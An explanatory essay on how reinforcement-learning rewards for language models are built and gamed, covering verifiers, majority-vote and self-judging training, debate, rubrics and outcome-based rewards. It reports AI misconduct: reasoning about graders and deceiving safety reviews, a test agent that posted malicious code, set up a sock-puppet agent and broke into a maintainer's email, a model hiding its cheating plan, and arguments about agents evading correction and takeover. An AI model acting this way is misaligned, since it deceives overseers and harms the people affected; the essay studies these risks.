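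Even a check without errors only measures performance on the training problems. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO on arithmetic puzzles with a restricted version that, every ten steps, kept only the largest component of the change to each weight matrix. Ordinary GRPO earned clearly higher rewards in training but did only slightly better on new puzzles, so part of its rise in reward was specific to the training puzzles. The answers were correct and performance on new puzzles didn't collapse, so this wasn't gaming, but it shows that a rising reward can overstate progress even when the verifier is sound.

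Outsiders can't easily tell how common serious gaming is in current training. A LessWrong post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes a report on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded. The researchers found plenty to study, but wrote that successful reward hacking "remained very low" in all the training environments over the period they examined, though they could only count the cases they observed. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, discusses transcripts in which models reason about their graders and deceive safety reviews.

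### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, thinks that training for high scores could end in catastrophe. In the AI Safety Foundation's Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*.

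Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called preference tuning a temporary band-aid. They argued that it teaches a model to get high scores rather than to want to help people.

Christiano's example came from a test of an Anthropic model by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model, working as an agent, posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When a project maintainer got in the way, it set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The test shows a model treating a human check as an obstacle to get round, but it doesn't show which reward in training, if any, produced the behaviour.

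His forecast rests on much more than gamed rewards, including how soon he expects AI to far outperform people, so the studies of reward gaming can't confirm a probability of about 50%. They do show that a model trained on human approval can keep getting better at winning approval after it has stopped getting better at the task. This undermines one comforting reading of the argument about ceilings, in which such a model stops improving at the level of its judges.

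### Repairing the reward in time

Gao's curves describe a reward model that never changes. Developers can instead collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model before going on. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gold score becomes

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

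This is the same as adding up $k$ separate curves, so the result depends on how far the policy moves between repairs. As an example, we can set $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$.

| Distance covered before each repair | Gain in true quality per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

If repairs come at the right moment, each round adds 1.36 and the total keeps growing. If they come too late, every round makes the model worse. On this account, over-optimisation limits how much developers can get from one batch of labels, but not from many. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the gold judge is right about the new answers. Gao and colleagues didn't test the first assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

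Automatic checks are easier to repair than reward models. If a program has to pass every test, adding a correct test can reject more bad programs but can't let through any that failed before. Retraining a reward model on newly found mistakes changes its scores for many other answers, and some of those changes may create new mistakes that the policy can exploit. A team can also fix a faulty test once and use it in every later run.

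But developers can repair a reward only after they notice the problem. Special-cased code is often obvious to a programmer who reads it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) lists reward hacking among the "easily detectable" faults that developers can train away, and worries more about others. The misled raters suggest that reward hacking won't always be easy to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a network's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on their tuned model. A similar detector had been almost perfect at catching flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

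Attempts to stop a model from cheating can also make the cheating harder to detect. OpenAI's researchers found the cheating in their 2025 training run by having a second model read the first one's reasoning, which often stated its plan to cheat. When they penalised the first model for such reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing the plan down.

According to Patel's summary of their interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

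Rewards therefore differ more in how quickly someone can find and fix their errors than in whether they have any. A proof checker needs the least repair, since the main risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant, which a mathematician can check by reading it. Test suites need constant attention, but failures in later use often reveal what the tests missed. A reward model is hardest to repair where its raters can't judge the answers, because the same people would approve the same mistakes when labelling new answers.

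## Whether models can supply their own training signal

Fixing a flawed reward requires someone who can recognize the flaw, but on the hardest problems there may be no such person and no answer key. Several groups have therefore trained models on signals that models produce themselves, such as the answer a model gives most often, its assessment of its own work, or problems it invents. This raises the question of where new information would come from. An outside check, such as a Python interpreter, can provide some, but only some of these methods use one.

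### What people still provide

Yang and colleagues arrange training methods on a five-level ladder, according to what people must keep supplying while training goes on.

| Level | What people keep supplying | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A preference, answer or test for each training example | Human comparisons, or maths problems with an answer key |
| L1 | Standards that a reusable judge applies to new answers | A reward model |
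| L2 | Problems and settings, but not scores | Rewarding a model's most common answer |
| L3 | Broad goals, limits and starting materials | A model that writes its own practice problems |
| L4 | Goals, safety limits and independent audits | An idealised loop in which problems, rewards and model all adapt together |

An answer key belongs at L0, even if a program does the marking, because every new problem needs a new answer. The ladder doesn't count what people contributed before training began, so a model at L3 may still have learned from human text and may run its code in a language people designed.

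A higher level doesn't make a method more reliable. Majority voting and proof checking are both at L2, since neither needs a person to score each answer, but a proof checker can reject an answer that the model gives every time.

### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions without showing it the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 answers, and the updated model produces the next labels.

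For a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC, an easier competition | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Training on one test also improved the model's scores on the others, so it didn't simply memorise its own answers. The failure on GPQA makes sense, because the model started barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and a vote among near-guesses gives it little to learn from. A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 48.1% to 53.0% on GPQA.

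Whether a vote helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model correctly answers the earlier question about the sum of the primes below 20 in 40% of attempts.

| | Scattered errors | One common error |
|---|---|---|
| 77 (correct) | 40% | 40% |
| 78 (counts 1 as a prime) | 15% | 50% |
| Other answers | 45%, none above 15% | 10% |
| Most common answer | 77 | 78 |
| GRPO advantage of a correct answer | +1.22 | −1.00 |

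When the model's errors are scattered, the correct answer, 77, wins about 99% of votes held among 64 samples, so training is almost the same as with an answer key. When one wrong answer, 78, is common, it wins nearly 80% of the votes. Each win makes 78 more common and so more likely to win the next vote. Once all 64 answers are 78, the model has a perfect score by its own measure, and it stops learning from the question because every answer gets the same reward.

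*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes each round, and breaks it by checking answers with a tool. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also labels some answers as wrong. Stricter conditions help if errors are usually less popular than correct answers. They would do harm in the example, where requiring 45% of the vote would reject the correct label in the first column and keep the wrong one in the second.

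If training on one question didn't affect a model's answers to others, voting could at best raise its accuracy to that of its initial majority vote. Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded this limit. On AMC, a smaller model's single-attempt and majority-vote accuracy both kept rising during training. They attribute this to the labels improving along with the model. If practice on questions where its errors are scattered makes the model more careful about what counts as a prime, the correct answer, 77, may overtake 78 in the vote before training reinforces the error too strongly.

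Some of the gain may have little to do with the votes. Yang and colleagues note that rewards given at random, or only for correct formatting, have also improved some models by drawing on behaviours the base model already had. They also report that prolonged training on majority votes can make a model collapse into template answers that agree with one another while accuracy falls. Adjusting the training settings can delay the collapse. Rewarding a model's confidence in its answers, another method at L2, tends to show the same rise and decline. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the field still lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

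### Models that judge their own answers

Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most proofs. A model can instead score its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues, made this idea well known. As Yang and colleagues describe the method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each, and trains on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The trained model then writes and scores the next batch. A successor, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model compare its own judgements, so that it is trained to judge as well as to answer.

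In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from judging its own answers and how much more it gains from a better judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had already had extensive post-training, on 3,000 maths problems, changing only the judge between runs. Each judge reasoned in writing before scoring and was not given the correct answers.

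| Judge | Average on five maths competitions | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.20% | 15.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.67% | 15.68% |
| The model itself | 38.84% | 17.84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.29% | 16.36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.88% | 16.48% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge this model | 43.41% | 18.75% |

Self-judging raised the maths score by 3.6 points, less than half the gain from the best judge. A judge's value didn't depend on size alone: the small model was a better judge of its own work than a Llama model with nearly five times as many parameters. Ordinary reward models, which give a number without reasoning, did worse than most of these judges. The best of the three tested led to a score of 36.12%, and one lowered the score to 29.75%.

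The best judge was trained on 18,774 of the small model's own answers, which GPT-OSS-120B had marked right or wrong. Using it as the judge produced a better model than using GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate run, a version that was given the correct answers did no better, at 43.24%. A 32-billion-parameter judge can apparently detect the mistakes of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging for training small models, but the developer of the strongest model available has no stronger model to use as a judge.

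Small flaws in a judge can also ruin a training run. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers were expressions such as matrices and equations. The verifier was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer was equivalent. With GPT-OSS-120B as verifier, the model's average score across several tests rose from 13.3% to 31.8%. With a small specialised verifier, it fell to 9.5%, although that verifier had agreed with human markers on 82.7% of 168 difficult cases. About one in six of the answers it accepted there was wrong, and a model can learn to produce more of whatever a verifier wrongly accepts. On problems with mostly numerical answers, where equivalence is easy to check, the small verifier worked almost as well as the large one.

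However, the agreement figure predicts these results poorly. A rule-based checker agreed with people on only 6% of the 168 cases, yet the model trained with it improved slightly, to 16.3%. Aggarwal and colleagues chose cases where this checker disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model, so the 6% reflects how they picked the cases more than how often the checker errs in training.

### Drift between a model and its judge

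A fixed judge's weaknesses don't change, so developers can look for them. When the model and the judge learn together, the judge can come to approve answers that nobody else would accept. Yang and colleagues saw this in their system, SPELL, when its verifier learned only from its own majority verdicts. The verifier's errors built up until it marked every answer correct. They limited the problem by testing the verifier on questions with known answers, which shows that an outside check can be useful even when it covers only some of the problems.

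Using a separate judge doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a policy trained against a judge that wasn't given the correct answers learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. These answers could also fool judges from other model families.

A model may be a poor judge of the answers it most needs to correct. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts, such as a cause swapped with its effect or a reversed condition in code. Models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without a user's comment about what was wrong.

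The researchers took cases where a small model had repaired the error only when it had the comment. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the model's two answers, one repaired and one still wrong, and asked it to choose the better one. Gemini picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could repair without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed the comment to repair.

Some errors are harder to notice, which would make them harder both to fix and to judge, so the gap doesn't show that being unable to fix an error causes a model to misjudge it. Whatever the cause, the model's verdicts are least reliable on the problems it can't already solve, and those are the ones self-training would have to use to teach it something new. Even on those problems, Gemini was right far more often than wrong, so its verdicts were still informative, at least when no policy was being trained against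 them.

### Setting problems with a computer as referee

An improving model will eventually solve most of the problems people have collected for it. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write and solve its own programming problems, and used Python to check both the problems and the solutions. Each problem uses a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might sort a list and remove duplicates, turning [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

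1. The model writes a program and an input, after seeing some of its earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different.
2. Python runs the program to get the output, and the system discards programs that fail.
3. The system hides one of the three parts. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or work out the program from examples.
4. The model makes several attempts, and Python checks each. An input other than [3, 1, 3] also counts if the program turns it into [1, 3].
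5. Training rewards the model for correct solutions and for having set a problem of suitable difficulty.

If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1, \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A problem the model solves in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one it solves in seven gets 0.125. Problems it never solves or always solves get no reward. Many similar systems use $\bar r(1 - \bar r)$ instead, which is highest for problems the model solves half the time.

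The method improved the average scores of models specialised in code by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Two 7-billion-parameter models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had trained only on code problems. Models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples did slightly worse overall. These results show that people needn't write the training problems, but they don't address the sceptics' argument, which relies on comparing models over many attempts.

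R-Zero, another 2025 system, trains one copy of a model to set questions and another to solve them. It labels each question with the solver's most common answer, so it isn't limited to code, but nothing outside the system checks the labels. Training also favours questions at the edge of the solver's ability, where its answers disagree and the majority vote is least reliable.

In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the checkers too. Starting from about 100 keywords, it wrote small programs that each generated puzzles of one kind and checked the solutions. After filtering, 418 kinds of puzzle remained. One asks for the path across a grid of numbers with the lowest total, and its checker calculates that total exactly. Claude might make mistakes solving a large grid in words, but it can write a short program that solves it correctly.

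Training on these puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on AIME 2024. On BIG-Bench Hard, training with code checkers produced a relative gain of 14%, compared with 4% for training on solutions written by Claude. Adding more kinds of puzzle also worked better than adding more puzzles of the same kinds.

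| Method | Who sets the problems | What decides the reward | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | People | The model's most common answer | None |
| Self-judging | Mostly people | The model's own verdict | None |
| R-Zero | A copy of the model | The solver's most common answer | None |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | Yes |
| ReSyn | Puzzle programs written by a stronger model | Code written by the stronger model | Yes, but the code may test the wrong thing |

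Running Python code can confirm an answer, but not whether the problem was worth setting. Yang and colleagues report that models left to write their own problems tend to recycle familiar ideas, and that the range of problems can shrink over successive rounds. Even in mathematics and programming, the models may keep filling in the same templates. Developers counter this by filtering out near-duplicates, rewarding novelty or, in a system called SPICE, having the model base its problems on documents. The documents add new material, but most of it still comes from people.

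### Giving a weaker judge some help

Developers who lack a judge as capable as the model they are training might help a weaker one judge it. One old proposal is debate, in which models argue opposing sides and a judge decides between them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles with known solutions. A strong model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model read the exchange and decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also read the proposer's arguments without a critic.

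The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers so that a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
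| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

Where debate helped, judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more valuable correction because approving a wrong answer trains a policy to repeat it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds rarely changed the verdict. On code, having a second proposer argue for its own answer did not provide the same benefit as having a critic.

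In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. With only five pairs, and the two conditions always present or absent together, the results can't show which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues also measured only the judges' labels and didn't train a model on them, so we don't know whether a policy would learn to exploit the critic too.

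Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, gave the weaker model the easier job of commenting on the stronger model's answer, for example by noting a missing case. The stronger model then revised its answer. On 60 AIME problems, comments from a model that scored 40% by itself raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with another pair of models.

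The comments may explain only part of the improvement. When the researchers chose comments that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the revised IFEval answers still scored 68.3%. Much of the improvement could come from having a second try, and the experiments don't include a model that revises without a comment.

To make the improvement permanent, Jin and colleagues trained the stronger model to behave without comments as it had with them. They kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, so this training still depended on an outside check. The IFEval score reached 68.7% and stayed there. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a best of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training, so the science result is weak evidence of lasting improvement.

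### What a model can learn from itself

One argument against models supplying their own training signal is that a closed loop can't create information. This is the data-processing inequality again, with the model's own answers as the signal and a majority vote as the processing. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a version of this as a theorem, which says that the vote can lose information about which answers are right but can't add any. The paper proposes using the whole distribution of answers instead, because a vote keeps only the most common one.

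The reply is that computation can make such information usable, as it did with the rules of Go for AlphaGo Zero. Suppose a model tends to say yes when asked to answer immediately whether 2,021 is prime. The model can also divide, and if it tries the primes in order, it finds at the fourteenth that 2,021 is 43 × 47. Training it on that result improves its immediate answer, even though the result already followed from the rules of arithmetic.

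In this example the model can also check its result easily, by multiplying 43 by 47. If it had made a mistake in one of the divisions and concluded that 2,021 was prime, it would have no such easy check. Repeating the calculation would expose a random mistake but not one the model always makes, which is how 78 wins the vote on the sum of primes. An interpreter doesn't give the model any facts about the world either, but it divides correctly, so it exposes errors that the model would make every time.

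So the theorem and the reply are compatible. Self-training can turn slow, unreliable reasoning into quick, reliable answers, and no information-theoretic theorem limits how far this could go when a problem's solution follows from what the model already knows. In practice, the limit is errors the model makes consistently, and the experiments without an outside check reach that limit. Computation also can't settle questions whose answers don't follow from what the model knows. Finding out whether a drug works or whether readers enjoy a story requires evidence from patients or readers.

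## Whether the gains reach tasks without a checkable answer

Readers can say whether they enjoyed a story, but they can't read the hundreds of thousands of stories that a model may write in training. Karpathy raised this problem in 2024, asking how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. In most attempts since then, a language model grades the answers using standards that come from people. A few instead measure what happens after someone reads the answer or acts on it.

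### Marking answers against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each worth some number of points. Developers turn it into a reward in four steps:

1. People or a language model write the criteria.
2. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. The points an answer earns, divided by the points available, become its reward. GRPO then uses this number as it would a pass or a fail.

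Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, and the policy writes three.

| Criterion | Points | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot has a clear structure | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The keeper changes during the story | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| The ending is surprising but makes sense | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

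The average reward is 0.6, so training makes stories like A and B more likely and stories like C less likely. It doesn't favor either A or B over the other, though most readers might prefer one of them. The rubric gives no points for good sentences, so training doesn't encourage them. Once the model meets all three criteria every time, every story scores 1 and the model stops learning from the rubric.

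Models also learn to game a fixed rubric. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model against one. Its stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps, but its reward kept climbing. They then had the judge compare stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward for that criterion was the share of its comparisons that it won. They also added a new criterion every 100 steps, which got half the total weight while the older ones shared the other half.

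If the ending is the newest criterion, the three stories might now score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 25% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in the keeper | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ending | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

A now ranks above B, and the judge can still distinguish between two stories that both meet every criterion. The researchers chose the 100-step interval after they had trained models on a single criterion each. Each model's performance on its criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of its stories peaked around step 100 and then fell, a pattern much like the over-optimisation curves Gao's team measured for reward models.

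During training, the judge was a fixed copy of the model from before training. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained models with their instruction-tuned starting models on FictionBench, a set of fiction prompts. The trained models won 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. At 4 billion they won 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories 70.5% of the time, so the improvement did not appear only in GPT-5.2's judgements.

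None of these comparisons included a human writer. The trained model still lost to an untrained model twice its size, though its win rate rose from 12.1% before training to 40.0% after.

Motwani and colleagues work out when a judge can improve a policy at all. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true quality between two of the policy's stories. The average gain from keeping the one the judge prefers is

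$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta| \times \nu,$$

where $\nu$ is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If two stories differ by 10 points on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. It falls to zero if the stories all become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart, and below zero if the policy finds faults that the judge likes. A judge that never improves will probably reach one of these points eventually.

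This method still uses human judgement. People no longer assess each story, but the researchers wrote the criteria by hand, and the judge learned what a clear plot is from human writing and earlier tuning.

The method also worked on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, using 13 general criteria drawn from the benchmark's own rubrics. It raised the model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Without pairwise comparison, the gain was still 13.4%, whereas in fiction removing it cut the win rate from 73.9% to 55.7%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can mark health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, almost as facts, while "a clear plot" is a matter of degree.

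### Making an expert's comments go further

A good editor can judge stories better than a small language model but has time to read only a few. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to get more from each expert judgement. They trained a policy against a grader built from the same starting model. At intervals, they had an expert write detailed comments on the policy's latest answers, used the comments to update the grader, and continued training.

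Stronger models stood in for the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 scored short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored plans for AI safety experiments by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained Qwen3-8B and Haiku directly on these expert scores, which raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods recovered.

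| How the grader worked | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| With the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| With rubrics based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| After fine-tuning on the expert's full comments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Graders that learned only from the expert's scores, without the comments, broke down sooner as training went on. This is probably because a grader can learn more from a comment that the ending contradicts an earlier scene than from a mark of 62.

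The savings are large, but a human expert would still have a lot to read. The rubric method for stories used about 3,000 gradings, so direct training must have used about 150,000. The 80% result would take around 7,500 gradings, or 1,250 hours at ten minutes a story.

In this method, the expert decides what is good. Full recovery means matching a policy trained on the expert's scores, so the method makes the expert's judgement easier to obtain but doesn't improve it. The experts were stronger models than the policies, and no experiment tested a policy that already writes better than its expert. Even the expert's scores stopped being a good target after long training. The policy's answers became too alike, and the researchers had to end the run by hand.

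Human experts' judgements may be harder to imitate than Claude's. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, James Evans (2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and telling the judge to act as a scientist helped little. A 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on the ratings beat leading models by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists about as closely as human peer reviewers agree with each other.

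But the scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A policy trained on this reward model would learn to propose safe, familiar ideas. So expertise doesn't seem to remove the weakness Silver and Sutton saw in human prejudgement.

### Goals from users, scores from consequences

Silver and Sutton propose that users state a goal and that the reward come from measurements of the results. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output the reward as a single number. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

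Users would also report how satisfied they were, and developers would use those reports to adjust how the network selects and combines the measurements. For example, if a plan raised a runner's step count but made their bad knee worse, the runner would report being unhappy, and developers would adjust the network to give steps less weight. A few such reports could guide a lot of learning from measurements.

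The proposal deals with the limit on what raters can recognise, because nobody has to see in advance why an exercise plan is good. People still have to choose the measurements. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents trained this way could become superhuman, but argues that Silver and Sutton have no workable way to align the agents' goals with people's. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, an agent could raise it by fixing the tracker to a paint shaker. A sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise, or drug the user to increase hours of sleep.

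Developers normally find such problems by watching what an agent does, then fix them by switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects this to keep working for some time but to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction, since it could then behave well until nobody can stop it. The planning ability that lets an agent find strategies people would miss would also help it avoid being corrected.

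His more extreme examples depend on agents far more capable and independent than a fitness app, and he says his argument applies less to today's language models, whose behaviour comes mostly from human text. But the problem in the paint shaker example could arise without such a capable agent, even in a model whose behaviour comes mostly from human text. An ordinary health assistant could discover that users record more steps when they wear the tracker on their busier hand, and recommend that.

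User reports would reveal some of these tricks, but an agent can influence the reports too, for example by persuading the runner that pain is a sign of progress. *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes the more basic complaint that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict. A runner may have to give up an hour of sleep to get more steps, and someone has to decide how much each is worth because no sensor measures that.

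### When the reaction is the outcome

For some tasks, success depends on how people react. A joke succeeds if people laugh, and an advertisement succeeds if people buy the product. The argument for a ceiling depends on raters judging an answer before its consequences are known, but in these tasks people's reactions are the consequences. A comedian has to guess what an audience will find funny, while a model could try thousands of jokes and learn from which ones get laughs. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the model to stay below the level of the best comedians.

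In Karpathy's other example, summarizing an article, readers can say whether the summary is clear and useful, but they can't say whether it's accurate unless they've read the article.

Readers' reactions are noisy, however. Suppose 3.0% of readers click on one headline and 3.3% on another. An editor would probably see no difference between the two. Reliably measuring the difference in click rates would take about 27,000 readers per headline, and a training run needs scores for a huge number of headlines.

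Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained Walter, a system that writes posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky, without publishing any of its posts during training. They collected existing posts with their likes, replies and reposts, then subtracted each user's usual level of engagement so that famous users had no advantage. To score a new post, they multiplied its similarity in meaning to each old post by the old post's success on a scale from 0 to 1, and used the highest result as the reward. A similarity of 0.6 to the most successful old post would give a score of 0.6, while a similarity of 0.9 to a post with half that success would give 0.45.

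This makes the reward easy to compute, but it also limits the model in the way imitation does. Apart from some penalties for echoing and repetition, a post earns the highest reward when it means the same as the most successful human post, and a better idea that resembles no human post scores badly. Krishnan and Evans report better posts and more stable training, but they left a thorough evaluation for later and didn't compare Walter with human writers. To find out whether training on reactions can produce better posts than people write, someone would have to publish the model's posts and count the responses.

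Persuasion has the same structure if the reward is how far listeners change their minds. That is a clear outcome to optimise, but listeners may come to believe something false, like the people whom Wen and Zhong's tuned models misled. Human judgement may not limit how persuasive a model can become, which is a reason to be cautious about training models to persuade.

### Progress in writing and professional work

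Training on mathematics and code might also make a model better at other tasks, because habits such as checking one's work are useful in almost any task. Researchers could test this cleanly by training a base model only on checkable problems, then evaluating the quality of its essays and advice. Commercial models can't provide this evidence, because their developers also train them with reward models and rubrics.

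R1's training provides partial evidence. Its last round improved the model's general replies far more than its mathematics, probably because that round added reward models.

Whatever the cause, models are getting better at work that has no simple answer key. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) gives examples. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called AI output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later, he said agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with postgraduate degrees in finance weeks or months.

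The most direct comparison with human experts is in writing. In a 2026 New York Times quiz that Todd cites, readers preferred AI-generated text to writing by famous authors, including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin, more than half the time. Fiction is written largely for readers to enjoy, so this is evidence of skill. But a quiz can only use short passages, and much of what makes a novel good develops over hundreds of pages.

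The evidence from sales is less favourable. According to Todd, about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue. On average, these books therefore earn less than half as much as other books. The gap may partly reflect who publishes them and how little those publishers spend on marketing.

In research, the results depend on which quality people are judging. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 AI agents wrote 936 papers. In blinded comparisons with recent human preprints, raters scored the agents' papers higher for rigour and measured claims, but lower for novelty and significance. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) adds that most of the agents' experiments used small open models, so other agents could check the results by running the code. Outcome rewards train something close to this kind of rigour,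 but running code can't establish whether a result is important.

### Is the gap growing?

The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence for this gap is a test in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. They expect overall capabilities to keep improving quickly.

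In that test, Kapoor's team took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question. The papers' authors scored one attempt 2 out of 6 and the other 1. According to *Nature*, the system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabricated claims. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing unused.

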